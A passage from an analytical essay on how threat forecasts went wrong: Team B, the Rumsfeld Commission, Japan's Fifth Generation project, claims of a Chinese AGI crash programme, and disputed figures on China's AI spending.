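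Team B's forecasts were inaccurate. The panel expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It overestimated the range of the Backfire and the accuracy of the newest Soviet ICBMs. It expected a mobile system for shooting down missiles, which the Soviets never fielded. It also described an accelerating military build-up that the needs of the civilian economy would not restrain, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and did not speed it up again for nine years. Members of the panel and others called the Soviet build-up in missiles and bombers "unprecedented", but the Soviet Union added 1,050 launchers and bombers from 1968 to 1972, and the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before 1968.

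Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had worked on CIA estimates himself and was writing for a CIA history, so he was not a neutral judge, but the bomber and missile numbers don't depend on his opinion. Pipes continued to defend the project and said in 2003 that Soviet nuclear strategy had differed from the American one. The political scientist Richard Betts distinguishes Soviet military doctrine for fighting a nuclear war from Soviet leaders' willingness to start one. The doctrine was offensive, as Team B maintained, but the evidence on the leaders' willingness to start a war pointed to caution.

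Historians disagree about how much the Team B exercise mattered. Garthoff thinks its direct effect on the estimates was small. Pavel Podvig writes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the panel's conclusions influenced the agencies' estimates of Soviet intentions. The two accounts partly agree, because Garthoff accepts that CIA analysts became more cautious in what they wrote about Soviet aims. Outside the agencies, Team B supported the idea that American missiles would soon be open to a surprise attack, which advocates of the military build-up under Carter and Ronald Reagan relied on.

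### The Rumsfeld Commission

The Rumsfeld Commission, like Team B, was a group of outsiders who accused the agencies of complacency, but it was at least partly right. In 1995 the agencies had estimated that no country beyond the five established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the contiguous United States or Canada in the next 15 years. Republicans in Congress who wanted a missile defence system objected. A review by Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence, found faults in the estimate's method but no political bias.

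Congress then set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. On 15 July 1998 its members concluded unanimously that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with such a missile within five years of deciding to build one, and that American officials might get little or no warning. Critics complained that the members, unlike the agencies, had described what might happen rather than what was happening.

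On 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, though the agencies had expected a test of a two-stage missile. The third stage failed, but the launch showed that North Korean engineers had mastered techniques that a long-range missile needs, such as separating stages in flight. The commission had been right that the agencies were missing important progress.

The launch could not show that the five-year figure was right. North Korea did not successfully test a missile of intercontinental range until July 2017, so the agencies' 15-year forecast held. The commission's forecast is much harder to check, because its five years began with a decision that outsiders could not observe. A claim that a rival could do something within five years of deciding to do it may help a planner, but almost no later event can prove it false.

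### Why satellites cannot settle a dispute about AI

Photographs ended the argument over Soviet ICBMs because launch complexes were large, stayed in one place, took more than a year to build and had to be near a railway. Analysts also knew from the test range what to look for. They could therefore list the places where launchers might be and cross them off one at a time.

A trained AI model is a file of numbers that fits on a few storage drives, and its owners can copy it in hours and keep it anywhere. A drive that holds a frontier model looks the same as one that holds films. Counting copies of a model is also less informative than counting missiles, because each missile has to be built in a factory, while copying a model costs almost nothing, although running many copies at once takes many chips.

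Satellites can photograph the data centres where companies train models, but the pictures are evidence only of capacity, as the floor space of the Fili plant was. To estimate the models' quality from these pictures, an analyst has to assume how many chips are inside, how much of the time they run, what they run and how skilful the engineers are. The Air Force made the same kind of assumptions about shifts and learning curves in 1955.

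CIA scientists had to infer the weight and accuracy of Soviet missiles from radar and radio signals because no American had ever seen one. Today's analysts can run an open-weight Chinese model themselves, but they can't rule out that a company or the government has kept back a better one. They can ask what a hidden model would need, such as chips, electricity and researchers, and how likely they would be to notice it.

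## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1981-1992

In the early 1980s many Americans feared that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. Japan was a military ally, so the fear was mainly about industry. Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in memory chips and were taking customers from American carmakers. The evidence that they would do the same in AI was a research plan that the Japanese government announced in October 1981. The plan had a ten-year schedule and a numerical target, so when the project ended in 1992 people could compare the results with the plan.

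### What Japan announced

Histories of computing usually count four generations of machines, based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted its researchers to create a fifth. It launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 and ran it through a new body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT).

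According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, the researchers expected future computers to be used mainly for logical inference, which means drawing conclusions from a store of facts and rules called a knowledge base. They built the project around logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Suppose the programmer enters the facts that Hana is Aiko's mother and Aiko is Ken's mother, and the rule that a mother's mother is a grandmother. If someone asks who Ken's grandmother is, the computer finds the grandmother rule and searches its facts for people who meet the rule's conditions. Each use of a rule counts as roughly one logical inference. A realistic problem may take millions, so ICOT planned a parallel machine, in which many processors would share the work.

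ICOT's main measurable target was a speed of at least 100 million logical inferences per second. Prolog, the leading logic programming language, then reached 40,000 at best, according to the British specialist David Warren in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. The planners wanted a 2,500-fold increase, on a type of machine that hardly existed yet. The American magazine *Creative Computing* reported in 1984 that the government expected to provide about $450 million over the decade and hoped industry would match or double that sum.

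The announcement also contained a much looser vision of computers that would handle knowledge as human experts do. Warren calls the original plan "broad and fuzzy". In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel writes that the planners included this vision for political reasons and that the public mistook it for the project's final targets.

### How the plan became a warning

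*The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had visited Japan, and Pamela McCorduck, a writer on AI, did more than any other book to spread the alarm in the United States. It argued that the Japanese were about to take over AI, another technology that Americans had invented.

As the claim spread, people began to describe the plan as if it were a forecast, although a government that commits money and staff to research cannot guarantee a discovery. The article in Creative Computing first described what the Japanese were "planning", then predicted that "those machines are going to be intelligent". Reviewing the book for the New York Times, Lehmann-Haupt (1983) wrote that it pointed "with a trembling finger" at a Japanese commitment to build a new kind of computer in ten years.

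Feigenbaum took the warning to Congress. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) commissioned and then stopped funding, describes how he told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and suggested DARPA as one of the institutions that could meet the Japanese challenge. DARPA had long funded his research, and two companies he had helped to found, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later won contracts under its new programme. Many computer scientists dismissed Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but legislators and their staff did not. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Battista pointed to what Japan had done to the American car industry and urged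 DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million Cooper was requesting.

### The American and British responses

Some companies had acted before the book appeared. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to the heads of computer companies that he feared Japanese firms would bring American advances to market first. Partly in response, William Norris of Control Data called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium whose members paid for shared research on chip packaging, software, computer architecture and computer-aided design. The companies that funded a programme received exclusive licences to its patents for three years. Roland and Shiman put MCC's spending at $300 million over eight years.

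Britain sent a delegation to the 1981 conference at which Japan presented its plan. The government then asked John Alvey, an executive at British Telecom, to lead an inquiry into how the country should respond, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). The inquiry led to the Alvey Programme, a five-year research effort costing about £350 million, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. Alvey's committee had recommended that the government pay 90 percent of the cost of some industrial projects. Hansard (1983), the official record of the British Parliament, shows that ministers refused to pay more than half because they thought companies with little of their own money at stake would lose interest in the results.

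The largest response came from DARPA, the part of the Pentagon that funds high-risk research. In September 1982 Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, proposed a six-year programme costing between $648 million and $730 million. He justified the cost by citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on some kinds of AI technology. The next draft, in May 1983, cited the Soviet Union instead of Japan as the main reason. The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million and promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Its summary justifies the programme by military needs and recent technical advances, and does not mention Japan.

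In Congress, however, the threat from Japan was the argument that did most to win the money. Cooper and Kahn had gone to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in computing and AI and were taking the wrong technical path. Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper told the historians, adding that the trip to Japan had been made specifically to gather material for the argument. Cooper said this after the Japanese project had disappointed people, and may have been less sceptical in 1983 than this recollection suggests. But Roland and Shiman report that Kahn also had little belief in the Japanese threat. President Reagan signed the law that funded the Strategic Computing Initiative on 8 December 1983.

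Over the next ten years DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the programme, more than twice what Japan spent on the project that had helped to justify it.

### Target and result

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the actual investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million. That conversion implies about 130 yen to the dollar, but a dollar bought about 220 yen in 1981. At the 1981 rate, the project cost about $246 million, little more than half of the $450 million the government had been expected to provide. This is also far below the $900 million or more that the project would have received if industry had matched the planned government money.

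ICOT's parallel machines reached their speed target, running at more than 100 million logical inferences per second. Warren calls this "quite remarkable" given the state of the field when the project began. But the 40,000 inferences per second of 1981 were steps in Prolog, while the later figure was for KL1, a language ICOT had designed for its own machines. Warren notes that a step in KL1 does somewhat less work than a step in Prolog. Unlike Prolog, KL1 does not search for solutions by itself, and its programmers had to decide how to divide a task among the processors. Warren still considered the gain more than a thousandfold.

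Despite this speed, Bibel judged the project's economic impact in 1992 to be "probably close to zero", but expected it to grow. One reason was that ICOT had built special hardware for logic programming. Such hardware takes years to design, and meanwhile the makers of ordinary processors, who sell far more of them, kept making theirs faster. By 1992, Warren writes, commercial processors matched or beat ICOT's earlier machines at running Prolog. ICOT's software also ran only on its own machines, so few outsiders could use it.

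Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces the June 1992 New York Times report on the project's close. The Japanese government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the research, said critics had once called the project too reckless and now complained that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

The foreign evaluators judged the project more kindly than the press did, but most of them had reasons to. The programme in ICOT (1992) lists ten overseas speakers, each with ten minutes, at an evaluation workshop in Tokyo on 3 June. Speaker after speaker urged the two MITI officials in the room to keep ICOT open. One of the speakers, the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992), compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the officials and called the group the "Logic Programming Mafia". Bibel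 had known the project's leaders since 1979 and admitted to possible bias.

Because they wanted the project to continue, their praise needs some discounting, but their criticisms deserve more weight. Shapiro accepted that ICOT had reached its technical goals and shown that its approach was practical. But it had not shown that this approach was better than the alternatives, and the commercial applications that supporters had hoped for had not come. Evan Tick, an American researcher who had spent a year working inside ICOT, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware ICOT's main failure.

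### What officials could have checked in 1983

When Congress voted, the project was about a year and a half old, and nobody could have known whether its machines would reach their target in 1992. But officials could have found out how good Japanese AI was at the time and what the project's purpose was, because its leaders were unusually open.

The 1981 conference was public, and its foreign speakers included Bibel. According to Shapiro's 1982 report on his visit to ICOT, one aim was to answer the accusation that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad, so ICOT planned to do original research and share the results with other countries. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (Reason, 1983), John McCarthy, the creator of the programming language LISP, similarly describes the project as a Japanese attempt to stop copying. These descriptions proved accurate when MITI gave the software away.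 Warren's *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (1982) had also assessed the project, and the reactions to it, in an American AI magazine a year before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out.

An official who read this material would have learned that ICOT had a plan, a budget and some respected scientists, but had not yet built a new machine. The best argument for taking the threat seriously, the comparison with memory chips, was also weaker than it sounded. American companies had already invented memory chips and shown that people would buy them before Japanese companies competed to make them better and more cheaply. ICOT was trying to invent something new, and nobody knew whether it would work or whether anyone would want it. Even if the machine reached its target rate of inference, that speed would not make it intelligent, just as a fast calculator does not understand the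 problems it solves.

In the May 1983 draft of DARPA's plan, Kahn proposed to raise the speed of American logic machines to 100 million inferences per second by 1990, the same speed Japan was aiming for at about the same time. If Japan's target was evidence that Japan would have such a machine, Kahn's was equally good evidence that the United States would. Kahn did not think research plans predicted results, and he argued with Cooper for months against fixed milestones. He liked to say that asking researchers what they would find was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe the American West before they set out.

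The forecasts behind the missile gap also went far beyond the evidence, but the Soviets hid their missile programme, while ICOT published its work and invited people to examine it. ICOT remained open afterwards. Hansard (1985) records that a British delegation visited ICOT and that ICOT's managers visited Britain in return, so governments could have compared the project's progress with its plan over time.

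### Other motives and useful results

Japan was never the only reason for the American and British programmes. In 1979, two years before Japan's announcement, the Pentagon had begun a $320.5 million programme to improve military chips. Kahn believed that several fields of computing were ready to advance and needed money, and Cooper wanted to move university research into industry. The Reagan administration was already increasing defence spending rapidly. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, found Britain's Alvey programme puzzling because the government funding it preached that the state should withdraw from the market.

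The programmes also produced useful work. DARPA never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, but Roland and Shiman credit it with some remarkable technical successes, and the agency carried the strongest parts into a new programme on high-performance computing. Warren ranked MCC's research alongside ICOT's among the best in the world. Philip Treleaven writes in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that European companies and universities previously had very little contact, even within one country. He considers the change in how governments organised research to be the project's main effect outside Japan.

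These are good reasons to think some of the money was well spent, but they do not make the claim about Japan more accurate. If the case for better military computers was strong, Cooper could have made it to Congress without citing Japan, and legislators could have weighed the cost against the military benefit. Instead, they voted partly because of a threat that DARPA's own director did not believe in, and they had no easy way of knowing that.

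## The claim that China has a national programme to build AGI, 2017-2026

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, but China has never announced a project to build AGI. Since 2017, Americans have nevertheless been telling officials that China has such a project, or that it is racing to build AGI first. Testing Chinese models cannot settle these claims about intent, because tests of what a developer has achieved reveal little about what a government has ordered.

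People who say that China wants AGI may mean that the head of a company hopes to build it, or that ministries fund some research towards it. They may also mean that the state is running a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, giving AGI priority for money, chips and scientists until it is built. A crash programme would give American officials the strongest reason to respond urgently, but there is less evidence for it than for the other two claims.

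### Altman's briefings to intelligence officials

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The blogger thezvi reproduces its passage on China in *OpenAI #16*. At a meeting in the summer of 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up with it. When they pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings, and after one of them he told an official that he would follow up with evidence, but he never did.

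Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project. One of them told the New Yorker, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, takes this to mean that Altman made it up, but the official didn't say that, and people raising money can also repeat rumours that they believe. Altman responded that he "does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way", which doesn't rule out that he described them similarly.

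The story may have started innocently. China's State Council published its AI development plan in July 2017, and someone who heard about it third-hand might have mistaken a public industrial plan for a secret project, though nobody has shown that this happened. It is also unclear what the official checked, or how thoroughly.

Altman already liked the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Marantz says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman emailed Elon Musk in May 2015 to propose a Manhattan Project for AI, and that China or Google took the place of the Nazis in the comparison, depending on the context. Some of OpenAI's leaders also considered using rivalry between countries to raise money. In 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder, promoted what staff called the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described its aim as "a prisoner's dilemma,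 where all of the nations need to give us funding". The company dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting, and Brockman has since said he was not serious about it. The episode makes a sales motive easier to believe, but it is not evidence about what China was doing.

The officials responded properly by asking for the evidence and, in at least one case, investigating the claim. But the public did not learn the result until 2026, so for almost nine years, anyone else who heard that China was running an AGI project had no way of knowing that an American official had looked into an early version of the claim and dismissed it.

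### The commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress 32 recommendations. In the first, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to make the project a priority. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reports that the commission proposed no specific investment strategies.

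The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". MeriTalk and Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered* both quote this wording, but a critique published the same day by the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the verb as "surpass". With either verb, the definition sets two standards. A system that only equalled people would meet the first but not the second, so Congress could not have known when the project was finished.

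Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to militaries, and he later became an under secretary of state. Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence to support Helberg's statement, and writes in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a few times, always in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg had not answered Lovely's request for comment when the article appeared.

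The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's view that the US and China are "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. But this view is about how advanced the two countries are across many technologies. They could be close in batteries, chips and drones without either one running a crash programme for AGI.

Lovely also points out that the commission's staff referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the text closely, but they are not evidence about Beijing's intentions.

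Lovely also points out that the 2017 Chinese plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. This is only slightly above a market forecast of $155 billion for China and below the $224 billion forecast for the United States. Lovely suggests that Chinese leaders would have predicted much faster growth if they had expected AGI by then. This is fair evidence about what planners expected in 2017, but weaker evidence about 2024, because they wrote the plan before the capabilities of large language models were known.

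The missing evidence is the most serious problem. Lovely accepts that China may be rushing to build AGI, but asks why, if there was solid evidence for Helberg's statement, the commission left it out. Commissioners may have seen classified material, since the commission receives secret briefings. If so, they could have written that their judgment depended partly on evidence they could not publish.

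Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied by relaying the impressions of the physicist Steve Hsu, who had returned from meetings with investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. By Gwern's account, Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. People there were confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on training one model without explicit support from the very top. Gwern gave this weight because Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, and so had no obvious reason to want to find apathy. Still, these were one visitor's impressions, reported second-hand, and people who knew of a secret programme would be unlikely to tell a visiting American.

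Gwern's second argument was about what winning would mean. If the United States reached AGI a year before China, China's leaders would know that it was possible and start a crash effort of their own. The United States would have a year to do something about it, and Gwern could not see what it could do short of sabotage or war.

Congress does not have to follow the commission's advice, and some officials who took office in January 2025 did not share its premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The first recommendation in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions.

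### What Chinese planners have written

The easiest check is to read the plans in Chinese, but the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous. *Tongyong* means general in the sense of "for general use", so an official who writes the phrase may mean a machine that matches people at nearly everything, or just AI that is useful in many industries. Personal Learnings, which reprints the newsletter High Capacity, argues that the few official texts to use the term seem to mean the second. In the current five-year plan, the sentence after the one containing the term uses *tongyong* to describe ordinary large models, and the English translator renders it there as "general-purpose".

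The official documents give AGI a small place. The State Council's 2017 plan mentioned AGI once, in a list of mathematical research topics. A Politburo statement in April 2023 told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI and to guard against its risks. Xi Jinping did not mention AGI when he addressed the Politburo's study session on AI in 2025. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and public services and does not use the term AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths" for AGI. Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach.

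This is good evidence that AGI is not the organising aim of China's public AI policy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. China's main economic planning body compares AI with the steam engine and electricity, technologies that benefit a country through wide use. American companies, by contrast, often describe AGI as something one side will get first and keep.

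The absence of AGI from one document is weaker evidence against the claim. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke confirmed that the AI+ document never mentions AGI but said this did not mean the government failed to understand AGI's importance. The document is about adopting AI, and a secret project would not appear in any published plan.

For that reason, the lack of a concerted move to centralise compute is more informative. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips, and China has fewer advanced ones than the United States (a later section estimates how many). A government in a hurry to build AGI would have to stop its companies from dividing up those chips. Transformer reports no such effort and calls centralised compute a necessary condition for a serious state-led AGI project. That may be too strong, since a government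 could instead back one company and let it buy what it needed, but that company would then visibly pull ahead of its rivals in chips.

Several writers agree that China is not racing, but not all of them reached that view independently. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that paper, Lovely's critique and another work by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh may be right about who tells the story, but that does not settle whether it is true.

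### The evidence that China wants AGI

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive calls it the company's primary objective. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from Georgetown's CSET, describes AGI as a goal of Chinese institutes and the national government too. CSET regards DeepSeek's success as confirmation that the United States and China are in a race to build AGI. Yet it also writes that the United States and its allies lack a reliable system for tracking China's progress, which is a reason to be careful about treating one model's success as confirmation.

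The term "AGI" has also become fashionable in China. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives the example in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* of an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. Qian advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by "China". A company raising money has reason to promise AGI whatever its government thinks. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to get there. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough and argues that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world.

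The state certainly funds AI, but it is hard to tell how much of the money goes towards AGI. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. But *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national AI strategies, repeats the Stanford AI Index's warning that reported private investment is not directly comparable with state-backed finance. A small private total therefore cannot show that the government is contributing little.

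In *An anon asks the question*, the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who argues that China's leaders have been fully committed to AI for at least a decade, and a Skeptic, who doubts their focus and urgency. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, because there was no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian has since raised the possibility that China could pursue AGI without appearing to.

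### Signs to list in advance

Almost any news about Chinese AI can seem to confirm a race if analysts decide what counts as evidence after they have seen it. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand what signs a crash programme would produce and what else might explain them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for an American government project, suggests using grid data to monitor data centres' electricity use, tracking chip smuggling, and listing the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. The table gives other signs.

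| Sign of a crash programme | Where it might show | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The state takes chips from companies and pools them | Company accounts, customers' complaints, deliveries to one site | Ministries are rationing chips during a shortage |
| Data centres use power that no known customer accounts for | Grid data, satellite photographs | Ordinary cloud computing |
| Leading researchers change jobs together and stop publishing | Author lists, conference programmes | Commercial secrecy |
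| Developers stop releasing open-weight models | Release records | Companies want to charge for access |
| Budgets grow without a stated purpose | Ministry and provincial accounts | Other secret work, such as weapons |

The sign about researchers has a precedent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that a secret bomb project was the likely reason.

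A sign of a crash programme is weak evidence if it would often appear without one. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst puts the chance of a Chinese programme at 10 percent, and expects company heads to talk about AGI in 90 percent of cases with a programme and 80 percent without. Hearing such talk should raise the estimate only to about 11 percent. If the analyst also expects the state to pool chips in 80 percent of cases with a programme and 5 percent without, discovering a pool should raise the estimate from 10 to 64 percent. Finding no pool should lower it to about 2 percent, provided analysts could be sure of spotting one.

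The clearest signs of a national AGI programme had not appeared by late 2026. Besides the lack of pooled compute, Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a Shanghai conference at which the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to close their models, and Xi again praised open source. Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced models at the same time. Such restrictions would deserve attention, but a government might also impose them to protect its companies' commercial secrets, much as the United States restricts its own technology without having a state AGI project.

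Secrecy could still hide a lot. A few hundred researchers could work inside a large company's data centres, where their share of the computing would be hard to tell from the rest. The armed forces could fund a team that never publishes. Leaders could also have decided on a programme but not yet begun to spend money on it. Satellites in the 1960s had a similar limit, since they could photograph missile silos under construction but not the decision to build hundreds more. An effort on the scale of the American companies' spending would be much harder to hide because of the chips and electricity it would need. Missing evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a large programme is under way today than to doubt that a small one exists or that one will start next year, and the signs need checking repeatedly.

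### Whether talk of a race could start one

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. Dean Ball, an American policy writer whom Qian quotes, said in December 2025 that China did not seem committed to AGI, but that a late change of mind could be dangerous because a country that starts late has to spend more to catch up.

American talk of a race could lead China to spend more on AGI only if Chinese leaders noticed it, took it as a guide to what the United States will do, and changed their plans because of it. They have surely noticed. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan whose first line declares a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, recalls a Chinese participant saying that the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing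 for safety rules. That one remark concerns a domestic argument over safety and does not show that Beijing increased its spending on AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026, published sixteen months after the commission called for a Manhattan Project, still contained only a promise to explore AGI.

Chinese leaders may also care more about what Americans do than about what they say. The Soviet missile build-up that American analysts failed to foresee in the 1960s followed an American build-up that the Soviets could see. Beijing could likewise see the chip controls and the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres even if no American spoke of a race. American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win at any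 cost would not do.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. It matters mostly because of how people reason about the stakes. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI will gain lasting power over all the others. Someone who believes this may think that even a 2 percent chance of a secret Chinese programme justifies an American crash effort. But if that effort had a 10 percent chance of provoking a Chinese programme that would not otherwise exist, the same reasoning would count against it. Officials who treat a small chance of a hidden programme as decisive should also estimate the chance that their own response would create one.

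## Counting China's AI papers and spending

Analysts can measure spending and research papers more easily than intentions. People who argue that China leads the United States in AI often say that it spends more or that its researchers publish more. Either claim can be true or false depending on how analysts count.

### Wang's threefold figure

On 18 July 2023 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was "on track to spend roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI" that year (House Armed Services Committee, *Man and Machine*, 2024). Later in his statement he left out the word "government" and said that the United States was spending "three times less than China". TIME also left it out, reporting that China was spending three times more than the US on developing AI tools.

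Five months later, Wang gave senators the figures behind the ratio. In *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2023), he wrote that China's government was on track to spend $14.75 billion, while President Biden had requested $5.5 billion for the 2024 fiscal year. The American request is a little over a third of the Chinese figure. But the footnote leads to a law firm's page on the American budget, and Wang gave no source for the Chinese figure.

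That number is the same as a forecast by the market research company IDC. CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023) reported IDC's estimate that spending in China's whole AI industry would reach $14.75 billion that year. IDC counts software, hardware and services for AI systems, according to Gao's *China's spending on AI systems will pass $26.7 billion by 2026*. Its total would include, for example, a Chinese bank's purchase of software to detect fraud. Wang had compared the expected AI spending of all buyers in China with the amount one American president had asked Congress for.

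Comparing the two markets gives the opposite result. IDC ranked China second, behind the United States, and the $14.75 billion was about 10 percent of the world total.

At the hearing, Representative Rich McCormick asked how the countries would compare if private money counted too. Wang agreed that American private investment was "an incredible sum" but said the large disparity was in military AI, where China was investing "3X more". He added that the Chinese armed forces spent 1 to 2 percent of their budget on AI and the Pentagon 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had made a similar tenfold comparison when he opened the hearing. Because the American defence budget is several times larger than China's official one, a tenfold difference in the share spent on AI means a much smaller difference in money.

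Wang's December statement cited a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for the tenfold figure. The South China Morning Post reported that CSET's researchers had examined more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts and concluded that China's military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. That would justify concern at the Pentagon, but it is well short of three times as much.

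Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, according to Transformer. In December 2023, Wang asked Congress for $300 million to prepare the Pentagon's data for AI, which is the kind of work Scale AI sells. The Pentagon's AI request had grown from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024 before he testified, so his testimony cannot explain that increase. He also told the subcommittee that the United States had "clearly raced ahead" in large language models, so he wasn't claiming that China was ahead in everything.

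### How CSET estimated the government's budget

Commentators had made the same mistake before. In July 2018 General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not explain how she arrived at these figures. She also did not say that the money came from the government or was for research, but others assumed both. An article in The Hill in 2019 compared her $70 billion figure with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research and development (R&D).

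CSET's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) tested whether Beijing was spending on this scale. It started with the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which recorded 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) of government spending on R&D. The ministry did not say how much of that was for AI, so Acharya and Arnold estimated the AI share from programmes that described their projects.

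To estimate AI's share of basic research spending, Acharya and Arnold used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of basic research. They searched grant titles and abstracts for terms such as "machine learning" and found 1,268 grants, worth 3.1 percent of the grant money. Under the foundation's own categories, AI alone received 1.2 percent, and AI and automation together received 3.2 percent. They therefore assumed that AI received 1 to 3 percent of all basic research spending.

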